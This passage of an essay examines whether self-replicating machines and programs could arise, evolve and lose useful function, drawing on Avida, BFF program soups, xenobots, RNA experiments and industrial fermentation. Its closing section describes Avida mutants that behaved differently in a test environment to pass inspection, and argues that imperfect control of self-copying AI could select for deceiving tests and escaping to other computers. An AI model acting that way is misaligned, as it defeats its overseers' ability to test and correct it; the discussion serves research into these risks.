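When the parts vary a lot, he recommends using the most complicated one. If we count the amino acids, fats and DNA letters in a bacterium as its parts, its score might be in the millions. He estimates that artificial replicators have so far scored in the tens or hundreds. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and they depend on how one measures complexity. Even so, including a single microprocessor among the supplied parts lowers the score sharply, because making a chip takes a lot of effort and an elaborate factory.

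Chirikjian also considers how disordered the parts are. A robot that takes parts from a neat array has an easier job than one that must find them in a heap. A cube can sit in 24 orientations. If its faces are all different and every orientation is equally likely, the robot needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information to identify its orientation. For a thousand such cubes in a bin, that comes to about 4,600 bits, not counting the information needed to locate them. If the cubes' faces are all identical, their orientation doesn't matter. A free-living replicator has to start with soil or rock, which is much more disordered than a bin of cubes.

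A simulation can remove most of these difficulties. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) designed a system of six kinds of small machine built from five types of block. Some of the machines copy a chain of coded instructions, while others sort the blocks, arrange them in the order specified and glue them together. He simulated each of the machines in a world without gravity, friction or rotation, where glued blocks never come apart and ready-made blocks are essentially unlimited. His model shows that the logic of replication requires little machinery in such an environment, but a real machine would also have to make the blocks.

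Chirikjian recommends that space factories make their own heavy structural parts, while people send light but complicated items such as computers and lasers, which engineers call "vitamins". Vitamins make replication easier to achieve, but they also limit growth. A 100-tonne factory that made 99% of its own mass would need a tonne of vitamins for each copy, so ten tonnes would allow ten copies, however much rock was available. A factory that made only half its own mass would need 50 tonnes per copy, and it too would stop when the vitamins ran out. Making a larger share of its own mass lets a factory produce more copies from each delivery, but it still needs deliveries unless it can make every part itself.

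This record is good evidence for the second premise. Skilled people have worked on the problem for decades, with computers, budgets and a clear goal, and haven't produced a free-living machine. A single random fault is very unlikely to produce one. This conclusion doesn't extend to a long series of retained changes, since bacteria arose without any engineers.

### Why machines tolerate change badly

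A lucky fault would also have to leave the rest of the machine working. Drexler addressed this in a paper on the evolutionary capacity of biological and mechanical systems, and the Futurismic blog post *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reprints his summary. Anything that evolves must regularly survive uncoordinated changes to its structure, sometimes benefit from them, and remain competitive after each one. Organisms meet this condition, but designed machines generally don't. They don't need to, because a designer can change many parts at once, and a half-finished design can be useful as an idea even if it wouldn't work as a machine.

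The Foresight Institute gives plumbing as an example. Replacing a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one also means replacing the fittings, valves and supports. If each change needed its own mutation, perhaps ten mutations would have to happen together, and a machine with only one of them would probably leak.

Organisms can tolerate large changes in how they develop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of frogs that have lost their tadpole stage and hatch as small frogs. The Mexican axolotl, a salamander, has done the reverse and breeds without ever becoming an adult. This is partly because genes work more like a recipe than a blueprint. A change early in the recipe can alter the whole body, while a late one may only adjust a detail. Von Neumann also preferred a list of building steps to a description of the finished machine.

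Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whom Freitas and Merkle quote, gives a more general reason. Every organism descends from a long line of ancestors that each differed slightly from their parents and still worked, so an organism's design tends to have similar designs that also work. A human designer can go straight to a very different design that has no similar working designs.

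Two readers of the Futurismic post objected. One had noticed that some programs still mostly run after someone deletes random sections of their code, and that a computer can keep running with a damaged disk. The other complained that people apply a double standard, calling an organism tolerant if it can still live and breed but calling a machine broken if it does anything less than its full job.

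The second objection is a good one. A replicator should be judged by whether it still makes copies. A machine whose product line has failed but whose copying equipment works passes, as von Neumann's machine with D′ does. Fragility makes it hard for a machine to gain a complicated new ability by accident, but does much less to prevent it from losing an old one.

The Foresight Institute argues that even a replicator with rigid hardware could evolve if small changes to its code led to other workable designs, because evolution acts on variations in the instructions. A highly compressed code might make this possible. One altered bit could specify a wider pipe, and the building process would resize the valves and fittings to match. Design software already adjusts connected parts when an engineer changes one dimension.

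### Designing replicators that can't evolve

Evolution by natural selection requires things that multiply, pass on their traits and sometimes vary. A useful replicator has to multiply, so Freitas and Merkle concentrate on suppressing variation. They would not let machines exchange instructions, as bacteria exchange DNA, or add new sections to their own instructions. They also regard machines learning from their environment as a hazard.

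One of their safeguards is a checksum, a number calculated from the instructions. Before building anything, the machine repeats the calculation and stops if the result doesn't match. A random error has about one chance in 18 billion billion of getting past a good 64-bit checksum. But the checking equipment can fail too, and later errors would then go undetected.

Encryption doesn't have quite the same weakness. Under the Foresight Guidelines, voluntary rules reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, designers should encrypt a replicator's instructions so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". With a suitable cipher, one wrong symbol in the stored text scrambles a large passage when the machine decodes it. Almost no scrambled blueprint describes a working machine, so the error keeps the offspring from working even if nothing checks for it. In the compressed code,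 by contrast, one wrong symbol could produce a sensible redesign.

Both methods protect only the instructions. Chris Phoenix warned of "physical mutation", in which a badly made robot arm builds other arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. Such a defect could pass down the generations even if the plans stayed on the owner's computer. The danger is probably small, because a badly made arm can pass on only a few kinds of defect, but it's still a reason to inspect the machines as well as the files.

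Drexler concluded that building a molecular replicator "does not entail building a system capable of evolution", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He thought evolvability would be a separate and challenging goal. If he is right, a manufacturer that never pursues that goal gets most of the protection without extra effort.

### Why designers might want adaptability

Some designers may still try to build machines that can reprogram themselves. The NASA team was mainly interested in machines that would manufacture useful goods, but it thought a machine would probably need some ability to reprogram itself to survive and reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings.

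In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin think sixty years of robotics have shown that it is easier to let machines learn or evolve than to anticipate everything they might meet. For real-world uses, they call complete foresight "simply not a viable alternative". One option they describe is to release a much simpler replicator and let natural selection develop the rest. They warn that even very simple physical replicators capable of evolving might threaten humanity. They expect more controllable designs, with less need to adapt, to come first.

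Learning during a machine's lifetime need not lead to evolution. A mining robot could learn its way around a crater and still build offspring that start with the original program. But its owner would have a reason to pass on what it had learned, since every new robot would otherwise have to explore the crater again. Taylor and Dorin discuss this possibility, in which a parent copies the state of its control system into its offspring. A checksum for the whole program would then be useless, because the program is supposed to change. It would be much safer for the designer to keep the construction plans fixed and let only the navigation data vary, but an owner who wanted faster improvement might let other parts of the program vary too. Freitas and Merkle expect evolvable hardware to develop new capabilities faster than centrally planned machinery, and call this a temptation.

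The temptation is likely to be strongest in space, where designers also have the best reason to build foragers. The Foresight Guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but only discourage evolution. A self-sufficient lunar factory would break the first rule by working as intended. Its builders would have supplied all five capabilities on purpose, and if they also let it pass on useful changes, further changes could happen gradually.

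## Self-copying programs and structures that appeared without being written

Programmers can test the third premise, that the complexity a replicator needs does not arise by chance, far more directly than mechanical engineers can. They can fill a computer's memory with random code, run it and watch for anything that starts copying itself. Several groups have done this since about 1990, and self-copying code appeared in most of their simulated worlds.

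### The odds against a random program

Self-replicators look extremely unlikely to arise by chance, judging by the odds of finding hand-designed ones through blind search. Koza and Rice calculated these odds for some well-known designs in *Process for problem solving using spontaneously emergent self-replicating and self-improving entities*, a patent from the early 1990s. The odds are about one in 10^120 for the 80-instruction program that started Tierra, and about one in 10^91 for the simplest design they considered, a 100-cell pattern by Christopher Langton.

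Each of these figures gives the chance of finding one particular design, but what matters is the chance of finding anything that copies itself. John Koza's own experiment used a population of Lisp programs that could take in parts of one another or emit parts of themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that he found self-replicating programs among them by random search and then evolved them further.

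The best measurements come from Avida, a simulated world of short programs written in 26 kinds of instruction. Researchers usually start it with a hand-written ancestor because they had assumed nobody would find one by chance. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, considered the standard ancestor, which has 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. They tested a billion random programs of the same length and found 58 replicators. They counted only programs whose offspring could also reproduce, since many others split once into two programs that could not.

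Adami and LaBar relate the odds to the amount of information a replicator needs:

P = D^(−I)

Here P is the share of random programs that replicate, D is the number of kinds of instruction, and I is the information required to replicate, measured in fully specified instructions. With D = 26, a share of 58 in a billion gives an I of about 5.1. So a 15-instruction replicator contains only about five instructions' worth of necessary information, and the rest can vary a good deal. The share also depends on how often each instruction appears. When Adami and LaBar drew instructions in the proportions found in the 58 replicators, 14,495 of a billion programs replicated.

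In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion in all. They found 914 replicators, or one in about 228 million, and none among the programs of seven instructions. Nearly all of the 914 could evolve to reproduce faster, so replicators that arise by chance can also be evo-replicators. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) had already tested whether 170 replicators from a search of three billion random programs could evolve in this way.

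Experimenters can also overestimate what a replicator needs. In Amoeba, a Tierra-like system that A. N. Pargellis developed in the 1990s, memory starts out full of random instructions. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a version for which the designers chose 32 instructions, intending that a random program would need nine particular ones to copy itself. Unexpectedly, colonies appeared whose members had only seven. Neighbouring programs shared the pointers that mark which instruction runs next, so none needed code to keep its own. If each required instruction has a one in 32 chance of turning up in its place, needing two fewer makes success about a thousand times more likely.

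### A soup of programs that overwrite one another

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues let random programs rewrite each other. Their usual "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs are written in BFF, a variant of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and none is an instruction to reproduce. The programs have no task and are not scored.

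One interaction goes like this:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, making a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It starts at the first byte and works along the tape, carrying out instructions and skipping everything else. The instructions can move two markers, add or subtract one at a marker, copy a byte from one marker's position to the other's, or form a loop.
3. It stops at the end of the tape, at a loop bracket that has no partner, or after reading 8,192 characters.
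4. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup, along with any changes.

Because the tape consists of the programs themselves, a copy instruction overwrites code. Suppose that the first half, S, happens to contain a loop that copies it byte by byte over the second half, F. The soup then has an extra S and no longer has that F, which the researchers compare to food:

S + F → 2S

Each S can do the same to its next partner. But if S is in the second half, the other program runs first and may destroy it.

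The researchers looked for takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since thousands of copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They ran the experiment 1,000 times for up to 16,000 epochs, an epoch being one round of pairings, and replicators took over in 40% of the runs. In a few runs this happened almost immediately. Some controls help to explain where the replicators came from:

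| Setup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with a low rate of background mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random start | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs show that replicators were rarely there from the beginning. A single hand-written replicator took over about a fifth of the time, so three takeovers in 1,000 short runs suggest that only about 14 of those soups contained a replicator early on. Random errors weren't necessary either, because programs in the runs without mutation produced enough variety by rewriting one another.

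In one run, the researchers labelled every byte to trace its origin. The first replicator formed at about epoch 2,355, when copied fragments of code came together on one tape. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over. In another run, a replicator copied itself backwards, but the copies matched the original because its code was a palindrome.

### Where the first replicator comes from

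*Computational Life* credited most of these replicators to self-modification and interaction between programs. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, later weakened the claim. It introduced a detector that can recognise a replicator before it has spread. The detector runs a program next to random noise, runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and repeats this for five generations on several separate tapes. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

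In a BFF dialect with a more convenient copy instruction, the soup took an average of 2.5 million interactions to produce its first replicator. Each interaction can change two programs, so that amounts to five million programs tested. Knierim and colleagues compared this with simply generating programs at random:

- With all 256 byte values equally likely, they needed 29 million programs.
- With a coin toss deciding whether each byte would be an instruction, they needed 450,000.
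- With the byte value 64 added to the instructions, which makes it easier to start the two markers exactly one program apart, they needed 94,000.

So the soup isn't an especially good way to search for replicators, though the comparison depends on the mixture of bytes. When the team changed only one byte in a hundred at a time and kept all values equally likely, random mutation needed 440 million programs, almost ninety times as many as the soup. Random search did better than the soup once somebody had given it a little help by specifying which bytes were instructions.

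Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that joined copied fragments into longer ones beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the tighter limits. They appeared even when the team banned copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding and subtracting, although only 40% of those runs had produced one after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over, because a replicator can arise by luck but can spread only where programs can overwrite each other.

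### When the instructions change

How soon replicators appear depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all of 1,000 runs. A single byte in that version can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and longer replicators built on it.

They also emulated a real microprocessor, the Zilog Z80, with random programs of only 16 bytes. Early replicators used the processor's stack, an area of memory for temporary storage. The stack began at the far end of the joined tape, so any program that stored something on it wrote into its neighbour. Later, replicators that used the Z80's block-copy instructions, which move a whole stretch of memory at once, usually replaced the early ones.

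Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, divided about half a million random 32-byte Z80 programs into 32 groups and set each group a polynomial to calculate. In the basic version of the rule, a correct program always got an interaction, while an incorrect one had a 30% chance. An interaction didn't copy anything by itself, so a program still needed its own means of replication to spread.

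The earliest replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could do arithmetic, so fewer tasks were solved. Performance recovered after block-copy replicators took over, because these needed only a few bytes for copying and had room left for arithmetic. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and two related ones, another kind of replicator evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop, but it took over much more slowly. Without the tasks, which favoured compact code, it had not finished taking over after ten million epochs.

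The clearest case in which no replicator appeared on its own was SUBLEQ, a language that can in principle carry out any computation. Its single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it took 60 bytes, so they devised a variant in which 25 were enough. In both versions a hand-written replicator often took over the soup quickly, but no replicator arose from random bytes in billions of executions.

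Adami and LaBar's formula helps explain the difference. The BFF dialect's rate of one replicator in 29 million random programs corresponds to only about 3.1 fully specified bytes. If all 25 bytes of the SUBLEQ variant's replicator had to be exactly right, the odds would be about one in 10^60. The true odds are better, because some bytes can probably vary and other designs may exist, but they would have to be roughly 10^50 times better for billions of attempts to have a good chance of producing a replicator. Even surroundings that allow any computation must also make copying short to specify.

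### Clusters of frog cells

The nearest physical case involves living cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from early embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and left them in a mild salt solution. Groups of about 3,000 cells stuck together into spheres and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let them swim. Many people call these clusters *xenobots*.

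The team put 12 spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimming spheres pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into a new swimming sphere, which the team moved to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Dishes without parent spheres produced no offspring, so the loose cells weren't clumping by themselves. Nobody had altered the cells' genes or bred them for this behaviour.

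The spheres stopped replicating after one generation in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring in each generation were smaller and fewer than in the one before, until they were too small to swim. The researchers helped by choosing the largest offspring as the next parents.

The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters designs and keeps the better ones, to look for parent shapes that would replicate for longer in a physics simulation. The best shape they could make was a C, whose mouth collected loose cells. They cut and burned clusters into this shape by hand. Three trials with C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection cut short the trial that produced two.

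The offspring of the C-shaped clusters were spheres. The algorithm had improved the first parents, which built bigger offspring, but the offspring didn't inherit the improvement. It is therefore doubtful that the clusters count as self-replicators under a definition that requires a machine to pass on the instructions for further copies. Their cells contain a frog's genes, but those genes don't encode the shape the clusters were cut into. Kriegman and colleagues say that nothing in the clusters clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or description.

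In a commentary in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues), Kriegman described the process as essentially sculpting the right material into the right shape. The result depended mostly on the material, because each loose cell could already stick to others, grow cilia and run on energy stored in the egg. Loose motors and circuit boards would do none of this if pushed together.

### What the surroundings supply

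Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything outside a self-reproducing system that it needs in order to work. According to *More Recent Developments*, he judged a replicator's independence by how complicated a frame it required. A BFF program needs an elaborate frame, in which the computer supplies the energy, reads every instruction correctly, stores each byte without decay and keeps providing partners. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter that carries out the instructions is also fixed, so the programs never have to build or maintain it.

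All 914 of the smallest Avida replicators likewise contain the same three built-in instructions, which copy an instruction, set aside memory for an offspring and split the offspring off. Adami and LaBar point out that if one letter meant "replicate the entire sequence", replicators would be very easy to find. Something close to this happened in an earlier simulation by Walter Fontana, where programs were functions that took other functions as input. The population often filled with the identity function, which returns its input and so copies itself when applied to itself.

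It is therefore largely fair to object that the experimenters built most of the replicator into the world and left only the last few bytes to chance. The objection is weaker for the Z80, whose designers had no interest in replicators and included a block-copy instruction because programmers often need to move data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did make the chip's surroundings more forgiving, by joining programs in pairs and wrapping memory addresses around so that a random program couldn't write outside the tape, but the chip could already copy. If useful general-purpose equipment often happens to make replication easy, then the richness of these worlds is less artificial than it looks.

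The sceptic still has a much stronger case for physical machines, because software replicators don't need the constructor, the hardest part of von Neumann's scheme. A program *is* its description, so once a computer has copied it, there is nothing left to construct. One instruction can also turn any byte into any other, so a program can copy itself over a neighbour's code as easily as into blank memory, whereas no comparable operation turns a lorry into a lathe. A random fault in a factory therefore can't lead to self-replication as directly as a random program can.

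Ordinary computers are much closer to the simulated soups, since they already have copy commands, storage and power. *More Recent Developments* mentions a suggestion that evolving programs might one day persist "in the wild" on the web. But ordinary computers also have barriers that experimenters remove. Greenbaum and Pargellis, in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, list the absence of write protection among Amoeba's significant features, whereas an ordinary operating system normally stops one program from overwriting another's memory. People also don't usually run random bytes. A self-copying program is much more likely to come from a small change to working code that already copies files, sends messages or starts other programs, since such code already contains most of the necessary information.

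The third premise is therefore false as a general statement about replicators, though for now it is a good guide to physical ones. That could change if a factory could build any machine from a file, including another such factory, and accepted orders without a person checking them. A physical replicator might then need to be little more than a file that orders the next factory and sends it a copy of itself.

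## How selection removes useful work from things that copy themselves

A replicator built to be useful may not stay useful, contrary to the fourth premise. Von Neumann's D′ shows that a machine can lose its function and still copy itself. Such machines often become more common than the faults that produce them, because a machine that has stopped doing useful work has more time and material left for copying. Its descendants can gradually replace the machines that still do useful work.

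### The arithmetic of idling

Suppose that a population of self-replicating machines contains *workers*, which do their intended job, and *idlers*, which only copy themselves. Idlers copy themselves at rate r. Work costs a worker some time and energy, so workers copy themselves at the lower rate r − c. Starting from W₀ workers and I₀ idlers, the numbers after a time t are

W = W₀ e^((r − c)t)

I = I₀ e^(rt)

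and dividing the second by the first gives

I/W = (I₀/W₀) e^(ct)

The copying rate r has cancelled out, so the idlers' advantage depends only on how much working slows copying. If crowding destroys the same share of workers and idlers, that loss cancels too, and the idlers' share of the population keeps rising after the population has stopped growing.

If working lowers the growth rate by c = 0.1 per day and there is one idler per million workers at the start, idlers equal workers in number when e^(0.1t) reaches a million, which takes about 138 days. The owner would notice very little for most of that time, since idlers make up only 1% of the population after 92 days. After 184 days they make up 99%. Starting with a thousand times fewer idlers would add only 69 days to each of these times, whereas halving c would double them.

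A population with no idlers at the start will acquire them if workers sometimes turn into idlers. If this happens at a rate u, much smaller than c, the numbers draw level after a time of about

t = ln(c/u)/c

This result holds only if idling can arise by mutation and be inherited. A design that cannot mutate has no idle descendants, and a robot that stops working because its gripper has jammed may still build offspring with good grippers.

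For selection to remove useful work, working must also slow down copying. A machine with more power than it can use doesn't copy itself any faster by idling. If the work supplies something the machine needs to make copies, c is negative and machines that work outcompete those that don't.

Finally, idlers spread only if the owner removes them too slowly. If the owner scraps them at a rate k, the exponent becomes (c − k)t, and idlers become rarer whenever k is larger than c. In the example, scrapping slightly more than a tenth of the idlers each day would be enough. Animals face the same problem, because a cell that stops doing its work for the body can multiply faster than its neighbours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the biologist Hoenigsberg's argument that animals must have evolved ways of controlling such cells. Those controls sometimes fail, causing cancer, but they work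 well enough that most people live for decades with trillions of cells that keep working.

### Shedding whatever copying doesn't need

In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory tested what would happen to a molecule that only had to multiply quickly (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967, *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*). The team put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times, shortening the wait in stages to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

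By the end, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme was making 2.6 times as much RNA as before, and because each molecule was only about a sixth as long, the number of molecules grew 15 times as fast. The RNA had lost the ability to produce viruses much earlier, after the fourth transfer.

According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. One of the lost genes was for part of that enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* objects that this RNA was not self-replicating, because the enzyme did the copying. This is a fair point about definitions, and it also explains the result. The experimenters supplied fresh enzyme in every tube, so a molecule gained nothing by carrying the instructions for it.

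Something similar happened in Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs. *More Recent Developments* describes how faster copiers evolved there, along with short parasites that had no working copying code and used their neighbours' instead. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, programs that exploited the parasites evolved later, as did programs that were immune to them. Such parasites can't take over completely because they need hosts, so their advantage shrinks as they spread. The formula above assumes that an idler's advantage stays the same.

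Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, ran a modern version with very small language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Each model printed a text that served as its genome. Running this text as a program trained a new model to print the same text. Printing errors acted as mutations.

Some of the genomes carried extra material, and Hintze followed what became of it:

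- One lineage carried 100 facts, and selection rewarded only accurate, cheap copying. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions it had started out knowing.
- Another carried a short story under similar selection. The computing cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the story lost 40% of its length.
- A third carried the controls for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and selection rewarded only the score. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps.

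The facts decayed even though no mutant gained by losing them. When c is zero, idlers have no advantage, but errors still turn workers into idlers and rarely turn idlers back into workers. Useful work therefore needs something that favours it, and reducing c, even to zero, is not enough.

Selection can also wipe out a population. When Hintze chose parents only by how fast they developed, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring couldn't copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. This is only slightly reassuring, because natural selection, unlike Hintze's rule, depends on whether the offspring work.

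### Bacteria that stop making the product

Industrial fermentation is the best test of the fourth premise, because companies already earn money from self-replicators. They engineer a microbe to make a chemical, then let it multiply in a tank. Each cell is a maker-replicator because it makes both the product and more cells, and the company has a strong incentive to keep it productive.

Growing a small frozen sample of bacteria until it fills a 200-cubic-metre tank takes 60 to 80 generations. Rugbjerg, Myling-Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse genetic error modes constrain large-scale bio-based production*, imitated this growth on a small scale with *E. coli* engineered to make mevalonic acid, a starting material for medicines, flavours and fuels. They moved five parallel cultures to fresh medium every eight hours for about 80 generations. Making the acid slowed the bacteria's growth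 by 30%, largely because one of the intermediate chemicals is toxic.

Mevalonic acid output held up for about 34 generations, then began falling by several per cent per generation. By about generation 70, the team could detect none. Meanwhile, the bacteria's growth rate had risen by about as much as production had been reducing it.

The team had put the genes for making the acid on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that also protected the cell from an antibiotic in the medium, so that a cell that lost the plasmid would die. The bacteria kept the plasmid, but the genes on it broke. Most of the damage came from mobile elements, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in a genome. By generation 70, more than 91% of the plasmids had an insertion at one of just six positions, in two of the three genes. The third gene stayed intact, probably because it removes the toxic intermediate,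 and a cell that lost only that gene would poison itself. The antibiotic selected for cells that had the plasmid, whether or not they still made the acid.

Rugbjerg and colleagues fitted a model much like the one above and estimated that producers turned into non-producers at a rate of about 2.1 × 10^−7 per generation. With that rate as u and c equal to 0.3, the formula gives 47 generations until half the cells are non-producers, which matches their own calculation. A tenfold reduction in u would add fewer than eight generations, while reducing c to 0.22 would add sixteen.

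Because of this delay, a strain could do well in a small trial and still lose nearly all its output at full scale. With a slightly lower mutation rate of 10^−7, the model predicts that fewer than 3% of the cells will be idle after 37 generations, about the age of a laboratory culture. After 60 generations, enough to fill a two-cubic-metre tank, it predicts that 96% will be idle.

The team found similar genetic damage in a second strain of *E. coli* and in one that made the acid with different genes. Industrial fungi also lose productivity. *The phenomenon of strain degeneration in biotechnologically relevant fungi*, a 2023 review, suggests that non-producing cells may gain a similar advantage in these fungi, but reports that the mechanism in most published cases is unexplained.

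A bacterium that eats the sugar in a commercial tank and makes only more bacteria is an unproductive replicator. Nobody designed it to be one, and the tank's owner doesn't want it. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general statement. Loss of function is a routine industrial problem, but its consequences are modest because the owner notices the missing product and can empty the tank.

### What the remedies cost

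The usual remedy is to keep runs short and start each one from frozen stock, so that nonproducing cells that arise in one run aren't carried into the next. This means giving up continuous production, which would get more out of the same tank. Even a short run needs many generations to fill a large vessel, which gives nonproducing cells time to spread, and if a few are already in the frozen stock, every batch starts with them.

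Rugbjerg and colleagues also tried to slow the takeover. They added salt to the medium, which narrowed the gap in growth between producing and non-producing cells. Separately, they put the production genes into a strain of *E. coli* from which other researchers had removed the mobile elements.

Their third method tied production to survival. They placed a gene that the cell needs for growth directly after the production genes, where the cell would read them all in one go, and deleted the original copy. An insertion that interrupted production would then usually silence the essential gene as well. The strength of the essential gene was hard to get right. They tried eight levels, and several of the resulting strains seemed likely to make the problem worse.

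| Change | Half-life of production | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More salt in the medium | 66 generations, up from 54 | Less product from the start |
| Strain without mobile elements | Production still well preserved at generation 89 | Less product |
| Essential gene tied to production | 63 generations, up from 53 | Slower growth |

In the tied strain, small copying errors that disabled a production gene without silencing its neighbour became more common. *Diverse mechanisms of bioproduction heterogeneity in fermentation and their control strategies* says this method kept production stable for over 60 generations, but that overstates the result, because output had halved by generation 63.

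A later project made the bacteria's growth depend on the product itself. A commentary on *Synthetic Addiction Extends the Productive Life Time of Engineered Escherichia coli Populations* praises the approach for avoiding the expensive additives that earlier methods needed. Because growth depends on the product, the approach should be harder for cells to evade than an antibiotic, which selects only for cells that carry a plasmid. But a mutation that left the growth genes permanently switched on would still let a cell grow without making the product.

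The problem goes away only when making the product helps the cell grow. Rugbjerg and colleagues mention lactic acid from *Lactobacillus* as one of the rare cases, and companies can run that process semi-continuously. Other producers can only delay the problem, which is often enough because the cells only have to keep making the product until the harvest.

### Who chooses the copies

Paul Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. He argued that AI systems able to copy themselves with variations would undergo natural selection and might spread beyond human control. People could reduce the danger by ensuring that only helpful systems survived, but he doubted they could do this, because self-replicating systems evolve in directions that are hard to predict or control.

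His best example comes from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to stop fast-copying mutant programs from taking over. He put each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked until mutants evolved that stopped copying themselves when they were in the test environment. They passed the test, went back to the main population and took over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, and mutants evolved that copied themselves quickly only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

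In the formula, Ofria was the owner removing unwanted copies at rate k, and selection reduced k. An inspector who looks for idlers also favors any idler that looks like a worker during inspections. Rainey stresses that Avida's programs are far simpler than modern AI, so the example shows that a test can fail this way, but not how likely an AI developer's tests are to do so.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which AI might evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment that nobody controls. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current methods firmly fit the breeder scenario, which he calls domestication. Developers set the benchmarks and choose which versions to keep, so selection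 should favour whatever they want, including obedience. But *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complicated, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare but catastrophic failures. They also expect a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. Their case for acting now relies heavily on the precautionary principle, because they admit that experts disagree about the size of the risk.

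Fermentation is a difficult example for Boudry. The company picks the strain, thaws the sample and owns the tank, so it has about as much control as any breeder could want. It still loses its product, because it chooses once and the cells then compete for 60 generations. The outcome depends on how much copying and competition happens between human choices. A developer that trains a model, tests it and installs identical copies leaves almost no room for this, so Boudry has the stronger argument about ordinary practice today.

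Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. Hintze notes that a system that copies its own file exactly has no heritable variation and can't evolve. But an AI agent may carry instructions, notes and tools as well as the file, and these can change as it works and pass to its copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model, with measurable thresholds for when that system has become too capable of evolving.

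The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Idling alone wouldn't justify such a strict rule, because an owner who removes idlers faster than they spread doesn't have to catch every one, and can find those he missed at the next inspection. Escape is a stronger reason for the rule, because a program that has copied itself to somebody else's computer may be out of reach by then. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* summarises the worry that any imperfect control will select for traits that help a system to escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Even Spiegelman's RNA, with almost no genes left, could adapt in this way. When researchers later added a chemical that partly blocked its copying, it became more resistant within 25 transfers.

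## How automated supply chains could come to reproduce themselves

A mine replaces its truck drivers with self-driving trucks because the trucks cost less. The steelworks that buys its ore automates for the same reason, and so do the power station, the truck factory and the firm that makes robots for all of them. If these firms together come to make everything they need, including new mines and truck factories, the result is aggregate replication, even though each firm may only have wanted to cut costs.

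This would be very welcome if the firms kept supplying people with cars and houses. It would produce an unproductive replicator only if the share of output going to people fell to nothing. Whether that could happen depends mostly on economics.

### Dyson's desert machine

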